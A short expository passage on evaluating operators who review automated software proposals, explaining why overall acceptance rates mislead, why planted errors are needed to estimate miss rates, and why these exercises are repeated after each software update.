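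The overall acceptance rate is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether an operator can tell good proposals from bad. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals and 80 are right. One operator accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 80 at random, which on average includes 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80 percent, the same as the software's accuracy. The unit therefore has to track acceptance of right and wrong proposals separately. It also has to plant enough errors to estimate how often an operator misses them, since someone who catches all ten planted errors may still miss one in four over the long run.

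The figures no longer apply once the software changes. If an update halves the false alarms, operators will still dismiss alerts that now deserve more attention. They will also keep trusting labels that have become less reliable if the new version performs worse at dusk. After each update, the unit should repeat the exercises with the planted errors and tell operators what has changed before they go back on watch.
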